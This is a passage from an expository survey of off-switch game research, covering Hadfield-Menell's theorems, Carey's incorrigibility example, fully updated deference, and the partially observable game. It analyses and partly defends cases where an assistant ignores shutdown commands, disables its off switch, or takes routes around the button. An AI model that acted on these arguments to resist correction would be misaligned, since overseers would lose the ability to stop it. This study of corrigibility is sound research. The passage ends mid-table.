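For a fuller analysis, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues gave the assistant a normal (bell-shaped) belief about U, with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and made the human Boltzmann-rational. She lets the plan go ahead with probability

π(U) = 1 / (1 + exp(−βU))

As before, a larger β means a more reliable human. (The 2016 paper uses β for the reciprocal of this quantity.) Their second theorem is

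Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × P(C)

Here π′ is the slope of π, and C is the event that she overrules the assistant's best guess. The proof uses a standard identity for normal variables, E[U π(U)] = μE[π(U)] + σ²E[π′(U)]. The left side is the value of waiting. If μ is positive, the value of acting is μ, and subtracting it from both sides gives the formula above.

The first term is what the assistant gains because her decisions follow U. This term is larger when the assistant is less sure of U and when a small increase in the plan's value makes her noticeably more likely to allow it. The second term is what the assistant would lose if she overruled it at random.

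With these two assumptions, the condition for waiting reduces to β > 2|μ|/σ². When μ is positive, the assistant believes that a good plan, worth u > 0, is exp(2μu/σ²) times as likely as a bad one worth −u. The human is exp(βu) times as likely to judge either plan correctly as to misjudge it. Waiting is better than acting if her odds of being right exceed the assistant's odds that the plan is good. Both odds are exponential in u, so the comparison depends only on whether β exceeds 2μ/σ².

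These are the values of Δ when μ is 1. At β = 1 she correctly judges a plan worth 2 or −2 about 88% of the time, and at β = 0.5 about 73%.

| Assistant's uncertainty | Faultless human | β = 1 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 1 | 0.08 | −0.13 | −0.27 |
| σ = 2 | 0.40 | 0.21 | 0 |
| σ = 4 | 1.15 | 1.01 | 0.76 |

Where Δ is negative, the assistant acts without asking. If μ were −1 instead, it would switch itself off without asking. It waits for every human, however unreliable, only when μ is exactly 0.

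An assistant is sometimes right to bypass the human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car has little doubt about what it should do, and the toddler is a poor judge of its driving, so showing the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible. But an assistant that wrongly considers an adult as unreliable a judge as the toddler will reason the same way, which is a safety problem.

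A designer can make an assistant more willing to wait by giving it more doubt than the evidence supports, but this can reduce what it earns. Suppose the bean buyer's owner errs 45% of the time. A robot with the correct belief of 70% acts and earns 1.0 on average. One programmed to believe 60% waits and earns an average of 2.8 − 4.6 × 0.45 = 0.73. One programmed to believe 50% expects to lose by either acting or waiting, so it switches itself off and earns nothing.

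Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found the same trade-off in simulations of a designer who programs an assistant for unknown customers. The assistant produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the correct Bayesian belief. Extra uncertainty strengthened its incentive to wait but made it less useful. Its usefulness fell faster when it had more actions to choose from, because an assistant that can't tell which of its plans is better can't choose well which one to show.

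### Two kinds of human error

A normal belief doesn't suit the beans, which are worth either 4 or −6. The Boltzmann rule assumes that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017) drop both assumptions in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*. They also object that the original analysis is not fully game-theoretic, because game theory requires rational players and the human in that analysis makes mistakes.

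Their solution is to treat her as a rational player with a random goal. With some probability she wants what is best for her, and otherwise she wants the opposite. She has only two options, so any mistake means choosing the worse one, and this description therefore covers every pattern of error. The plan can be good or bad, and the human can have the ordinary or the reversed goal, which makes four small games. The players' interests coincide in the two games with the ordinary human and are directly opposed in the other two. The robot doesn't know which of the four it is in, so it averages over them. It needs only five numbers to do this:

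| Number | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| P | Chance that the plan is good | 0.7 |
| v₊ | Average value of a good plan | 4 |
| v₋ | Average value of a bad plan | −6 |
| r₊ | Chance that she allows a good plan | 1 − e |
| r₋ | Chance that she stops a bad plan | 1 − e |

The value of waiting is P × r₊ × v₊ + (1 − P) × (1 − r₋) × v₋, which again gives 2.8 − 4.6e. This formula follows the proof by Wängberg and colleagues rather than their printed theorem, which has r₋ where 1 − r₋ belongs. Their corollary comparing acting with waiting also leaves out a term, so as printed it would never favour acting.

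The gain in generality is smaller than they suggest, because Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had already defined Δ for any belief and any pattern of human error, and needed the bell curve only for their second theorem. But the five numbers separate two kinds of mistake that the single error rate e combines. Suppose the owner stops every bad plan but also stops good ones with probability f. Waiting is then worth 2.8 − 2.8f, and the robot bypasses her once f exceeds 64%. If she instead allows every good plan but also allows bad ones with probability g, waiting is worth 2.8 − 1.8g, which is never less than the 1.0 from acting. The robot therefore has no reason to bypass an owner who approves everything, even though her oversight adds no value.

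### Several assistants

When several AI agents run at once, whether one of them should ask a human what to do may depend on what the others do. In *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games*, Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop (2025) give two assistants the same human supervisor. Each assistant can take either of two actions or ask her which to take. The paper defines the game as corrigible if it has exactly one equilibrium, in which both assistants ask.

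In one case, two industrial robots are unsure how to divide two resources between them. The right assignment is worth 4 and the reverse is worth 1. Both working on the first resource is worth 3, and both working on the second is worth 2. If the robots consider the two assignments equally likely, the payoffs imply that both ask only when the supervisor is right more than two thirds of the time. A single assistant facing an even chance of equal gain or loss would ask anyone who was right more than half the time. The threshold is higher for the pair because a supervisor's error when both have asked gives the worst result, whereas a robot that starts on the first resource without asking limits the loss.

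In that case, each assistant's best action doesn't depend on the other's. But the assistants may also think they could be in a game like rock-paper-scissors, where each one's best action depends entirely on what the other does. For some beliefs, an assistant then becomes more inclined to ask as the supervisor becomes less rational. Dable-Heath and colleagues describe this as emergent behaviour that is hard to predict by intuition. Designers therefore can't assume that a more competent supervisor will always make a group of assistants more willing to accept supervision.

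Dable-Heath and colleagues also consider an assistant defending a computer network against an attacker. Only the defender can ask for help, and the human sees the attacker's move before advising the defender. If the human never makes mistakes, the defender asks whenever it is unsure which of its actions is better against each attack. If the human answers at random, asking is never better than acting alone. Averaged over many pairs of games, the defender asks when it is unsure and the human is reliable, much as in the original game. With three actions instead of two, the defender tolerates fewer human mistakes. All these results are calculated equilibria, and the researchers leave open whether assistants that learn by trial and error would reach these equilibria or learn to move away from them.

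### When asking has a cost

In the original game, asking also takes no time or effort. Freedman and Gleave examine what happens when it does in *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*. The owner has to read the proposal and think about it, and the robot has to wait for her answer. Because the robot shares her reward, anything that lowers hers lowers its own. In the bean example, if asking lowers the reward by c, waiting for a faultless owner is worth 2.8 − c, and the robot stops asking when c is above 1.8. If she errs 10% of the time, it stops when c is above 1.34.

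Asking first gains little when a decision is small. If washing a mug is worth 0.04 with probability 0.7 and −0.06 otherwise, asking gains only 0.018, which almost any interruption would outweigh. Freedman and Gleave describe a household robot that asks whether to shut down before it picks up a mug, rinses a plate or touches a cushion. It would do nothing its owner disliked, but it would be practically useless. An optimal robot would often act without asking, although it might still switch off if its owner told it to. It is unclear whether to call such a robot corrigible, since in the original game, any action taken without asking counts as bypassing the human.

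### When the game repeats

An assistant that switches off in a one-round game gives up nothing, because there are no later rounds in which it could be useful. Freedman and Gleave extend the game to 100 rounds, with an action a that is worth −1 and an action b that is worth 1. The human can tell the assistant to switch off but can't force it to. Suppose the assistant proposes a and the human tells it to switch off. The assistant correctly infers that a is not worth doing. If it obeys, it earns 0. If it stays on and proposes b in the next round, it can earn up to 99. The optimal assistant therefore ignores the command.

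The assistant disobeys because the human has only two buttons, so a command to switch off can mean either "not this plan" or "no more plans". Freedman and Gleave fix this by adding a third button, "wait", which rejects the plan without ending the game. A human who knows that b is worthwhile would now press "wait", so a command to switch off implies that the assistant has nothing better to offer and no reason to stay on. The "switch to decaf" button changed the meaning of "stop" in the same way.

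This repair relies on her pressing the right button, which is harder when she has to judge a plan with many steps. If the assistant knows that she wrongly rejects good plans 10% of the time, it may sometimes override her. Freedman and Gleave suggest that she could approve only plans in which the assistant checks with her before each small step, since small steps are easier to judge. But the number of questions then grows with the length of the game, and so does the burden of answering them.

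They conclude that small, reasonable changes to the game can destroy its guarantee, so designers should not expect the guarantee to hold in real systems. The assistants in their examples usually fail by pausing or seeking more information, and rarely carry out the plan that the human has just rejected. They propose studying such behaviour as approximate corrigibility.

### Replies to the fragility argument

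In the comments on *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, Gleave defended a robot that asks only when it is unsure. He doubted that strict corrigibility was attainable or even desirable, since a robot that always asked would be tiresome. He acknowledged that his defence depends on the robot's uncertainty being well calibrated.

One commenter argued that the real danger is an assistant with a wrong model of the human, not the human's irrationality, which does little harm if the assistant knows exactly how she errs. This is true of her reward, but she can still lose control of the assistant. In the repeated game, where the assistant decides what to do with her answer, an assistant that knew she always pressed the wrong button could do the opposite of what she said. It would earn the full 2.8 in the bean example while disobeying every command. Freedman agreed that a wrong model of the human was a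 severe problem, and favoured methods that tolerate errors in the model because she thought eliminating them would require fully simulating human minds.

The same commenter doubted that people can safely judge small steps. A person who approved each bit that an AI system sent over the internet would have no idea what the whole message would do. Freedman accepted this too, and added that nobody knows how to choose the right step size. The CIRL paper treats making a paperclip as one action, but an action could as easily be bending a piece of wire or running a paperclip factory.

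One of the researchers behind *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* also replied. He said the paper had not discussed shutdown because he saw no difference between assistance games and reward learning in this respect. Optimal policies for both would tend to avoid being switched off. If he is right, the repeated game is the normal case and the one-round theorem applies to an unusual one.

The most far-reaching objection was that CIRL gives people only one level of control. They can correct the assistant's belief about what they want, but not how it forms that belief. The commenter wanted a system that would accept correction at every level. He suspected that the mathematics to describe such a system didn't yet exist, and that using Bayes' rule to reason about values might be part of the problem.

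## When a shutdown command tells the assistant nothing new

In the off-switch theorem, an assistant's only reason to obey a shutdown command is that the command is evidence against its plan. The assistant loses that reason if it cannot interpret the command as evidence or already has better evidence of its own. This can happen because of a programming mistake or because the assistant has finished learning.

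### A minus sign that should have been there

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives a simple example of the programming mistake. A robot can choose a safe plan, worth 1 to its owner, or a risky plan, worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The risky plan is therefore worth either 2 or −50. Only the owner knows θ. She gives the robot an order, and the robot decides whether to follow it, assuming that she gives the right order more than 99% of the time.

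In 90% of cases the robot has the correct formula. In the other 10% the minus sign has become a plus, and the robot calculates the risky plan's value as 2 + 52θ, which is either 2 or 54. This faulty robot has the right prior over θ and applies Bayes' rule correctly. Suppose θ is 1 and the owner orders the safe plan. By the robot's formula, the risky plan is better for either value of θ, so the robot interprets the order as a slip, which is equally likely under both values. Its belief about θ stays at 50%, and it carries out the risky plan.

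Adding an off switch changes nothing, because once the risky plan is under way, the faulty robot compares 0 for shutting down with 2 or 54 for continuing, and it treats the owner's command to stop as another mistake. The faulty formula and a θ of 1 occur together 5% of the time, and the resulting loss of 50 lowers the average by 2.5. Nothing in the game is worth more than 2, so the owner loses on average whatever orders she gives, and her expected result is about −1.05 even with the best ones.

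Carey notes that a wrong prior would have the same effect. If a robot had the correct formula but assigned zero probability to θ = 1, it would be certain that the risky plan was worth 2, and no order would change that belief. The off-switch theorem doesn't cover either robot, because it assumes that the assistant's belief about the human's reward is correct.

The robot would obey if it had enough doubt about the part of its formula that is wrong. Suppose it gave the formula a 10% chance of having the wrong sign, and thought that its owner pressed "stop" by mistake 1% of the time. The command would then raise its estimate of the chance of disaster from 5% to about 84% and lower the expected value of continuing to about −38, so the robot would stop. But people want an off switch mainly for errors they did not foresee. Carey argues that programmers would have to make the system uncertain about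 everything that could possibly matter, and that Bayesian reasoning over all possible worlds and values is intractable.

### Repairs to the button, and a small module

Programmers could instead force the robot to stop when told to. Carey tried this and several further repairs on the same game:

| How the robot works | What the faulty robot does | Can the owner expect a gain? |
|---|---|---|
| It decides for itself whether to stop | Ignores the command | No |
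| It has to stop on command | Stops | Yes, at least 0.9 |
| It has to stop on command, but can take a route where the button doesn't work | Takes that route | No |
| As above, with a large reward for stopping | Stops, but so does a robot with the right formula | No, she gets 0 |
| As above, with a reward for stopping equal to what it would otherwise expect, when the route costs it a little | Stops | Yes |
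| The same equal reward, when the route earns it a little | Takes that route | No |

The owner gets her 0.9 by ordering the safe plan and pressing "stop" if the robot starts on the risky one. A robot that has to obey the button still has a reason to avoid it, since it expects her to press it by mistake now and then. Soares and colleagues had found a problem with rewarding the robot for stopping, which is that too large a reward makes it seek shutdown. Setting the reward to exactly what the robot would otherwise get works only if the robot would lose a little by avoiding the button. Carey thinks it just as realistic that the robot could gain a little by getting rid of the button and using its parts or computing power for something else.

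Carey concludes that shutdown should depend on a small module that watches for the command and overrides everything else, and that is simple enough for programmers to verify rigorously. The rest of the system should have no incentive to remove, damage or ignore the module, and some small incentive to keep it, even if the prior, the reward function or the list of actions is wrong. He thought it quite feasible to describe such a system within CIRL, but did not do so. Verifying the module is easier than ensuring that the rest of the system has no reason to work around it. The table shows how hard that second requirement is to meet, and it is close to the one that Soares and colleagues could not meet. Still, a design that depends on one small piece of correct code is less demanding for programmers than one that depends on a correct theory of what people want.

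### Missing and superfluous features

Carey adapted his game from an earlier one in *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017), which studies a less drastic kind of error. In each round the owner orders one of several actions. The robot sees the features of every action, such as how much caffeine and sugar a drink contains, and θ is the list of weights the owner puts on those features. The rounds are independent, so the robot never has to plan ahead.

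Milli and colleagues compare a robot that always follows the human's latest order with one that estimates θ from all her orders so far and does what is best by that estimate. If the model is right, the estimating robot with the best policy never does worse on average than the obedient one. It obeys every order only if she never makes mistakes. Otherwise it obeys less and less as it learns, until it follows only the orders that are best for her. The more careless she is, the more she eventually gains from its disobedience, though the robot takes longer to learn from her.

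In further simulations, the robot had the wrong list of features. When the list included superfluous features, the robot was more obedient than it would have been with the right list, and it still eventually outperformed a robot that always obeyed. When features were missing, it was less obedient than it should have been and could do worse than the robot that always obeyed.

Omitting a relevant feature is more dangerous than including a superfluous one, because the robot can learn that a superfluous feature has zero weight. Suppose the robot describes coffees only by size, and its owner orders the medium because it is the only cup that fits the holder in her car. If the robot assumes that value rises or falls steadily with size, the best cup is always the largest or the smallest, so it treats her order as a mistake and never follows it. It could make sense of the order if its list of features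 also included "fits the holder".

The robot's obedience also depends on how it estimates θ. The best policy under a correct model uses the average of θ under the robot's belief, which combines the prior with her orders. A maximum likelihood estimate ignores the prior and picks the θ that makes her orders most probable. A robot using this estimate, with a generous cap on the size of the weights, has two properties that the theoretically optimal robot lacks. Milli and colleagues prove that it follows her first order whenever some θ would make that order best. Its actions also stay the same if it is wrong about β, her reliability. If it thinks she is more careless than she is, it infers proportionally stronger preferences, which leaves the ranking of actions unchanged.

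This gives the robot a test for missing features. For the first ten rounds, it obeys every order and checks whether an estimate from that order alone would have led it to the same action. If its list of features is complete, the actions should nearly always match. If they often don't, as with the medium cup, the robot keeps obeying indefinitely. In the simulations, a robot with this test did better than one without it when features were missing, and just as well when none were.

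Carey found that the test can fail when the robot's model misdescribes an order, because the test can detect only orders that the model cannot explain. Suppose the robot cannot tell decaf from strong coffee. It records every order as "coffee", and whenever it makes coffee it makes strong. The owner orders decaf for ten mornings. The robot predicted "coffee" each time, so it concludes that its model is perfect and serves her strong coffee from then on. If it confused shutting down with another action in the same way, it would permanently ignore instructions to shut down.

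Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually judge for themselves when to obey, but should err on the side of obedience until then. Their simulations used random features and simulated owners, so they give little evidence of how often real models leave out something important. They also don't show how to build in a bias towards obedience. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* leaves open whether designers could choose priors that favour deferring from the start.

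### Behaviour alone does not show what counts as a mistake

A robot that is wrong about how often its owner errs still assumes that she mostly acts in her own interest. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked whether a machine could learn even this by watching people. They model a person as a reward function R and a planner p, which turns any reward function into behaviour and contains all the person's skill, habits and biases. The machine sees only the resulting behaviour, p(R). They assume the best case for the machine, in which it already knows what the person would do in every situation.

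Even so, the assistant cannot work out R, because for any reward function there is some planner that produces the same behaviour. Suppose the owner always presses "decaf". She may like decaf and choose well, she may like strong coffee and always choose the drink she likes least, or she may not care what she drinks and press "decaf" out of habit. All three explanations correctly predict every press, so observing her on more mornings will not show which one is true.

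When several theories fit the data equally well, scientists usually prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of an account of a person by the length of the shortest computer program that generates its planner and reward function. Reversing both the planner and the reward takes only a few extra characters, so any sensible account is about as simple as the same account with both reversed. Some absurd accounts are among the simplest, because they need little beyond a description of the person's behaviour. One is that she wants nothing and merely behaves as she does, and another is that whatever she does at each moment is what she wants. A reasonable account must also record which of her actions were mistakes and how bad they were, so Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, with qualitative arguments, that it is longer. The results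 about simplicity assume a reasonable programming language, since a contrived one could make any chosen account short.

Suppose the robot in the bean example, which is 70% sure that the beans are fine, thinks its owner is equally likely to be always right or always wrong. She is then as likely to say "stop" when the beans are fine as when they are stolen. Her command therefore leaves the robot's belief at 70% and the plan still worth 1.0, so the robot buys the beans. Explaining herself wouldn't help, because an explanation is also behaviour, and a person who always did the opposite of what she wanted could give the same one.

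Assistance games avoid this problem by assuming a link between what people want and what they do, such as the Boltzmann rule. Armstrong and Mindermann call such an assumption normative, because it defines what counts as acting reasonably and nobody can derive it from observation alone. They think people share many of these assumptions and so often agree about when someone has made a mistake. Their result therefore does not rule out machines that learn preferences, but designers have to supply part of the model of the human themselves. If they get that part wrong, more observation may never expose the error.

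### Listening without deferring

A command can become uninformative even when the robot's model is correct. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note in their conclusion that if the robot has sources of information besides the human's decision, it may have an incentive to disable its off switch, consult those sources, and then decide.

Suppose the bean buyer's owner errs 10% of the time, so waiting for her decision is worth 2.34. The supplier's records of whether the beans are stolen are wrong only 5% of the time, so disabling the switch and following the records is worth 2.8 − 4.6 × 0.05 = 2.57. Suppose also that her errors are independent of the records' errors. If the records indicate that the beans are fine but the owner says "stop", the robot's belief that they are fine is 83%, and it expects to gain about 2.3 by buying them. If the records indicate that the beans are stolen but she approves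 the plan, the robot does better to stop. Once it has read the records, neither of her answers would change what it does. Unless the owner is faultless, a more accurate source of information could make disabling the switch worth more than waiting for her. Waiting for a faultless owner is worth 2.8, the most that any source could offer.

Hearing someone's opinion is therefore different from letting her decide. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, uses this difference against the off-switch theorem, whose authors described its reasoning as exactly analogous to the theorem that free information never hurts. In his example, an assistant considers booking a hotel for its owner. It believes that the booking is worth somewhere between −10 and 90 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking at once is worth 40 on average. If her answer always reflects her real preference, asking first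 is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. But if her answer is misleading with probability ε, asking first and obeying is worth

0.9 × 45 × (1 − ε) − 0.1 × 5 × ε = 40.5 − 41ε

This falls below 40 once ε exceeds about 1.2%. At 2%, asking and obeying is worth 39.7. The commitment to obey causes the loss, since an assistant that asked but could ignore the answer would still get 40. After a "no", it would expect the booking to be worth 2.8 and would make it anyway.

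The arithmetic is the same as for an owner who makes mistakes. Here Neth attacks the premise that the assistant has perfect access to the owner's actual preferences. That premise can fail even if she always knows what is best for her, because the assistant may mishear her, or she may lie or deceive herself about what she wants. Neth argues that an assistant designed to give no probability to such things would be a poor judge of people and of little use in many real tasks.

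Neth also challenges the premise that the assistant will value information. The theorem about free information covers decision makers that maximise expected utility and are certain that they will update by Bayes' rule. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst outcomes may refuse free information because it could mislead. Exact Bayesian updating is also NP-hard, so real systems will at best approximate it. According to Neth, any chance of updating wrongly is enough to make refusing information the best choice in some situation, but this doesn't show that such situations are common. In the bean example, a robot with a 1% chance of drawing the wrong conclusion from a faultless owner's answer would refuse to listen only if it was already more than 99% sure that the beans were fine.

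### Fully updated deference

The supplier's records made the owner's command redundant for one plan. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues that a sufficiently capable AI could reach the same position with respect to everything that people might tell it. He calls this the problem of fully updated deference, and set it out in an article on the website Arbital. The argument goes as follows:

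1. The AI is unsure which of several goals is the right one, and no single outcome does well by all of them.
2. It believes that people, left to themselves, would do fairly well by the right goal.
3. It begins to act on its best guess and sees its programmers reach for the off switch. This is evidence that the guess is wrong. Letting them switch it off now looks better than guessing again.
4. But it can also avoid being switched off, watch people until it knows which goal is right, and then pursue that goal more effectively than they could.
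5. At that point it has nothing more to learn from them and no reason to defer. If it foresees this, it already has a reason to resist shutdown.

For example, suppose a robot doesn't know whether its owner wants strong coffee, decaf or tea. It starts making strong coffee, and she lunges for the off switch. The robot now thinks decaf and tea are equally likely. The right drink is worth 10 if the robot makes it and 6 if she makes it herself, and the wrong drink is worth 0. Guessing is therefore worth 5 on average, and shutting down is worth 6 because she then makes the drink herself. Staying on to find out which drink she wants is worth 10 minus the loss from the delay, so the robot prefers to stay on if that loss is less than 4.

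Yudkowsky considers several ways to save the original idea and finds a problem with each. Designers might try to make the AI believe that it cannot learn the right goal by observation. But the AI accepted shutdown only because people's behaviour tracks the right goal, so observing that behaviour would also reveal the goal. Designers might instead make the AI believe that people act in ways that suit all the remaining goals at once, and so don't reveal which one is right. Then there is probably something the AI could do that would suit all those goals even better. And if no evidence could ever show which goal is right, the AI would act on the average of the remaining goals, exactly as if that average were a fixed goal.

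None of this hurts the owner if she wants one of the three drinks, because the robot makes it better than she could. But suppose she reached for the switch because the machine was waking the baby, and the robot's model doesn't include noise. The robot will find out that she prefers tea to decaf and then make tea despite the noise. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), a blog post that explains the argument, gives a harsher example. An AI wants to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. People urge it to shut down because they know more than it does about their favourite colour. The AI asks them what the colour is, and once they tell it, it no longer needs them.

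Yudkowsky thinks that any prior people currently know how to write down would end up far from what they value, even after all possible updating. The AI would then resist changes to its prior just as an ordinary AI resists changes to its fixed goal. Freedman and Gleave's commenter raised the same objection about having only one level of control. Yudkowsky says that to avoid this problem, the AI would have to believe that its conclusions about the goal will be wrong however it reasons, and that people reaching for the switch is a sign of this. He compares this to a puzzle in decision theory in which Death, who predicts perfectly, has told you that whichever of two cities you choose will be the wrong one. He offers the comparison as a research direction and does not claim to have a design. *The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) makes a similar distinction between an agent that treats its objective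 as settled, which sees no corrective value in a human override, and one that is really uncertain, which prefers to defer under the usual assumptions about calibration and human rationality.

### Replies from the defenders of assistance games

Stuart Russell, a co-author of the CIRL and off-switch papers, answers Yudkowsky in an exchange that *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* reproduces. He objects that the paperclip story works only if the AI's prior gives zero probability to every goal except coloured paperclips. A sensible AI would begin with a weak prior and converge gradually, while acting cautiously and asking permission. He also points out that "do nothing and keep observing" is itself a plan. The off-switch theorem implies that the AI should propose that plan and wait for an answer, unless it is already certain what people will decide.

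Russell's argument holds within the model. If the owner knew that the robot would work out what she wanted and serve it to her, she would gain 10 instead of 6 by leaving it on. If she switches it off anyway, a robot with a correct model of her must conclude that leaving it on has a serious drawback. Her command is then informative, much as pressing "switch off" became informative once Freedman and Gleave added a "wait" button. But the robot can draw that conclusion only if its model allows for such a drawback, for example noise.

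Yudkowsky replies that the AI stops asking when it expects no further useful evidence, which can happen long before it is certain. He accepts that a perfect rule for learning human values would be a great success. But it would produce an AI that needs no correction, and if the programmers had left out one line, the AI would not let them add it.

The underlying disagreement is about how much harm a small error does. Russell says that if a prior excludes the true goal but includes one that would give people 99.9% of the value, the result would still probably be far better than anything they could achieve unaided. Yudkowsky expects that maximising the average of any prior that people can now state would destroy everything they value. Hadfield-Menell's theorem that leaving out part of what someone cares about can harm her without limit gives Yudkowsky some support, since an omission that looks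 small can have large effects. According to the blog post, the crux is whether an AI could end up with a wrong model of human values that nothing can correct. The sign error and the medium cup are tiny examples of this, but they don't show how likely it is in a system whose designers worked hard to make the prior broad.

Rohin Shah, the lead researcher on *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning*, agrees that an ideal assistant would sometimes refuse to be switched off, but he sees nothing wrong with that. If a toddler in a rage wishes that its parents were dead, parents who care about the toddler will not oblige. He is also untroubled that an assistant which has learned everything ends up pursuing a fixed reward. Fixed rewards are dangerous because people expect to specify them wrongly, and this assistant would go to enormous lengths to get its reward right. If it had a billion years,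 spending a thousand of them to learn one more bit about what people want would use a millionth of its time. That would be worth doing if the bit had more than a one-in-a-million chance of doubling the value of the outcome.

Shah's defence applies to an assistant with the right set of possible rewards and the right model of how people's behaviour reflects them. He acknowledges that nobody knows how to specify either. In his view, assistance games describe mathematically what people would like from an AI but leave open how to build one. His reply to Freedman and Gleave did not claim that shutdown was an advantage of these games. Gleave has said that, as far as he knows, the researchers behind CIRL never believed that it solved corrigibility under the assumptions Carey introduced.

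Shah concedes that the margin for error may be narrow. A slightly wrong model of human behaviour might lead to a slightly wrong reward and still end in catastrophe, and the margin is narrower if nobody can switch the assistant off. He is not sure it is that easy to go wrong, because there is a great deal of evidence that people don't want to be murdered, and an assistant would have to misread all of it. This argument seems reasonable for murder, but it is less reassuring for the many things that people care about and seldom have occasion to show. Carey's worry concerns the first version of a system, which will probably contain mistakes, and Shah's argument doesn't justify leaving that version without an off switch that works regardless of what the system has concluded.

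An assistant that knew its owner's reward function perfectly could still learn something from her command. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues observe in a footnote that the human and the robot may have different information about the world, so a robot that fully knows the human's preferences could still choose an action that she knows to be disastrous. For example, the bean buyer may know exactly how its owner feels about stolen goods, but only she has heard that the police are watching the supplier.

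## The partially observable off-switch game: both sides hold private information

An assistant can have private information too. The bean buyer might have photographed the sacks and noticed mould that its owner cannot see. In the original off-switch game, the human knows everything the assistant knows, so the assistant loses nothing by waiting for a rational human to decide. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2025) dropped that assumption in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*. They point out that people worry about shutdown mainly for very capable AI systems, which are likely to have more sensors and faster computation than their overseers.

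### The game

The game starts with a state S drawn from a prior that both players know. The human and the assistant each receive an observation that depends on S, and neither sees the other's. The assistant then acts, switches itself off or waits for the human's decision, as in the original game. Both players receive a payoff of u_a(S) if the action goes ahead and u_o(S) if it does not. In all the examples below, u_o is 0. The state includes the human's preferences, which she learns through her observation, so the game still covers an assistant that is unsure what she wants.

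Garber and colleagues keep the other assumptions as favourable to deference as they can. The players are rational, share one payoff, and know the rules of the game. There is only one round, and asking does not reduce the payoff. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* had found that the original guarantee depends on these last two conditions. For most of their results, Garber and colleagues also assume that the players use an optimal policy pair. If the assistant still fails to wait, the cause must be how information is divided between the players.

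### Deleting files

In the main example, a human wants to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only she knows which. The assistant writes code that turns out to be compatible with either version 1.0 (legacy code) or version 2.0 (modern code), and only the assistant knows which. All four combinations are equally likely. Compatible code deletes the files, and does it faster on version 2.0. Modern code crashes version 1.0, while legacy code fails on version 2.0 without doing much harm.

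| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always waits, the human learns nothing about the code from being asked. She refuses on version 1.0, where she expects running it to yield −1 on average, and agrees on version 2.0, where she expects 2. The pair gets 5 in one case out of four and −1 in another, for an average of 1.

The assistant can improve on this by running legacy code without asking. When it sees that the code is legacy, it knows that running it won't cause a crash and is worth either 3 or −1. If it waited, the human would refuse on version 1.0, where the code is worth 3, and agree on version 2.0, where it is worth −1. Both decisions would be wrong, even though her reasoning is sound. With modern code the assistant still waits, because her refusal on version 1.0 prevents the crash.

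| What the assistant does | Legacy, 1.0 | Legacy, 2.0 | Modern, 1.0 | Modern, 2.0 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always runs the code | 3 | −1 | −5 | 5 | 0.5 |
| Always waits | 0 | −1 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| Runs legacy code, waits with modern code | 3 | −1 | 0 | 5 | 1.75 |
| Either player first tells the other what it knows | 3 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 2 |

The third row is the best the pair can do without messages. The assistant therefore bypasses a perfectly rational human half the time, which never happens in the original game when the assistant is unsure whether its plan is good.

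### Who can take the decision

The payoff in the last row of the table is 2 whichever way the information flows, but the direction affects who can decide. If the assistant reports the type of code, the human knows everything, and the assistant can wait every time. If the human reports her version instead, the assistant knows everything and never needs to wait. A designer who compares only the payoffs has no reason to prefer the arrangement that leaves the human in charge.

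The assistant's observation is redundant if it carries no further information about the state once the human's observation is known, that is, if O_A is independent of S given O_H. Garber and colleagues prove that when the assistant's observation is redundant, there is an optimal policy pair in which the assistant always waits, and when the human's is redundant, there is one in which the assistant never waits.

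The assistant can safely leave the decision to the human, even if she does not know what it saw, when its observations would add nothing to what she knows. Suppose neither player can see what type the code is, and the assistant's only clue is a log file that records the operating system version and is sometimes out of date. The human has not read the log, but she would learn nothing from it because she can see the version itself. The original off-switch game also meets this condition. The new result is more general because neither player has to know the whole state.

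The proposition guarantees that at least one optimal pair has this form, but there may be other optimal pairs. For example, after the human reports her version, the assistant could switch itself off when the code is incompatible and wait when it is compatible, while she approves every request. This pair also earns 2. She would answer requests half the time, but her answers would make no difference, so counting how often an assistant waits can overstate how much the human controls.

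### When more information is better for both

Between the two extremes, each player knows something the other doesn't. Intuitively, the assistant should wait more often as the human learns more. Before testing this, Garber and colleagues establish how extra information affects the payoff.

Blackwell's theorem covers a single decision maker, and a 2010 result of Lehrer, Rosenberg and Shmaya on games with common interests yields a counterpart for pairs of observations. One pair of observations gives at least as high a best payoff as another in every off-switch game exactly when it is more informative. This version of the theorem needs a stricter definition of noise than Blackwell's.

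Suppose two coins are flipped. The human sees one and the assistant sees the other, and the assistant's action is worth 2 if the coins differ and −1 if they match. The best pair of strategies earns 0.75 on average. Now suppose the players no longer see the coins, and a machine instead reports to the human only whether they differ and reports nothing to the assistant. This report isn't enough to work out how each coin landed, so information has been lost. But the best average payoff rises to 1, because the human now has the part of the assistant's information she needs to approve the action exactly when the coins differ.

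The definition therefore allows only coordinated noise, which is added to each player's observation separately. The noise may depend on a shared random draw, such as a coin toss that decides whether both players get noisy observations, but it may not carry information from one player's observation into the other's. With that restriction, giving either player better information never lowers the best payoff.

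### A better-informed human, asked less often

The payoff can rise while deference falls. In a variant of the file game there are three equally likely versions of the operating system and two equally likely types of code:

| | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 1 | −5 |
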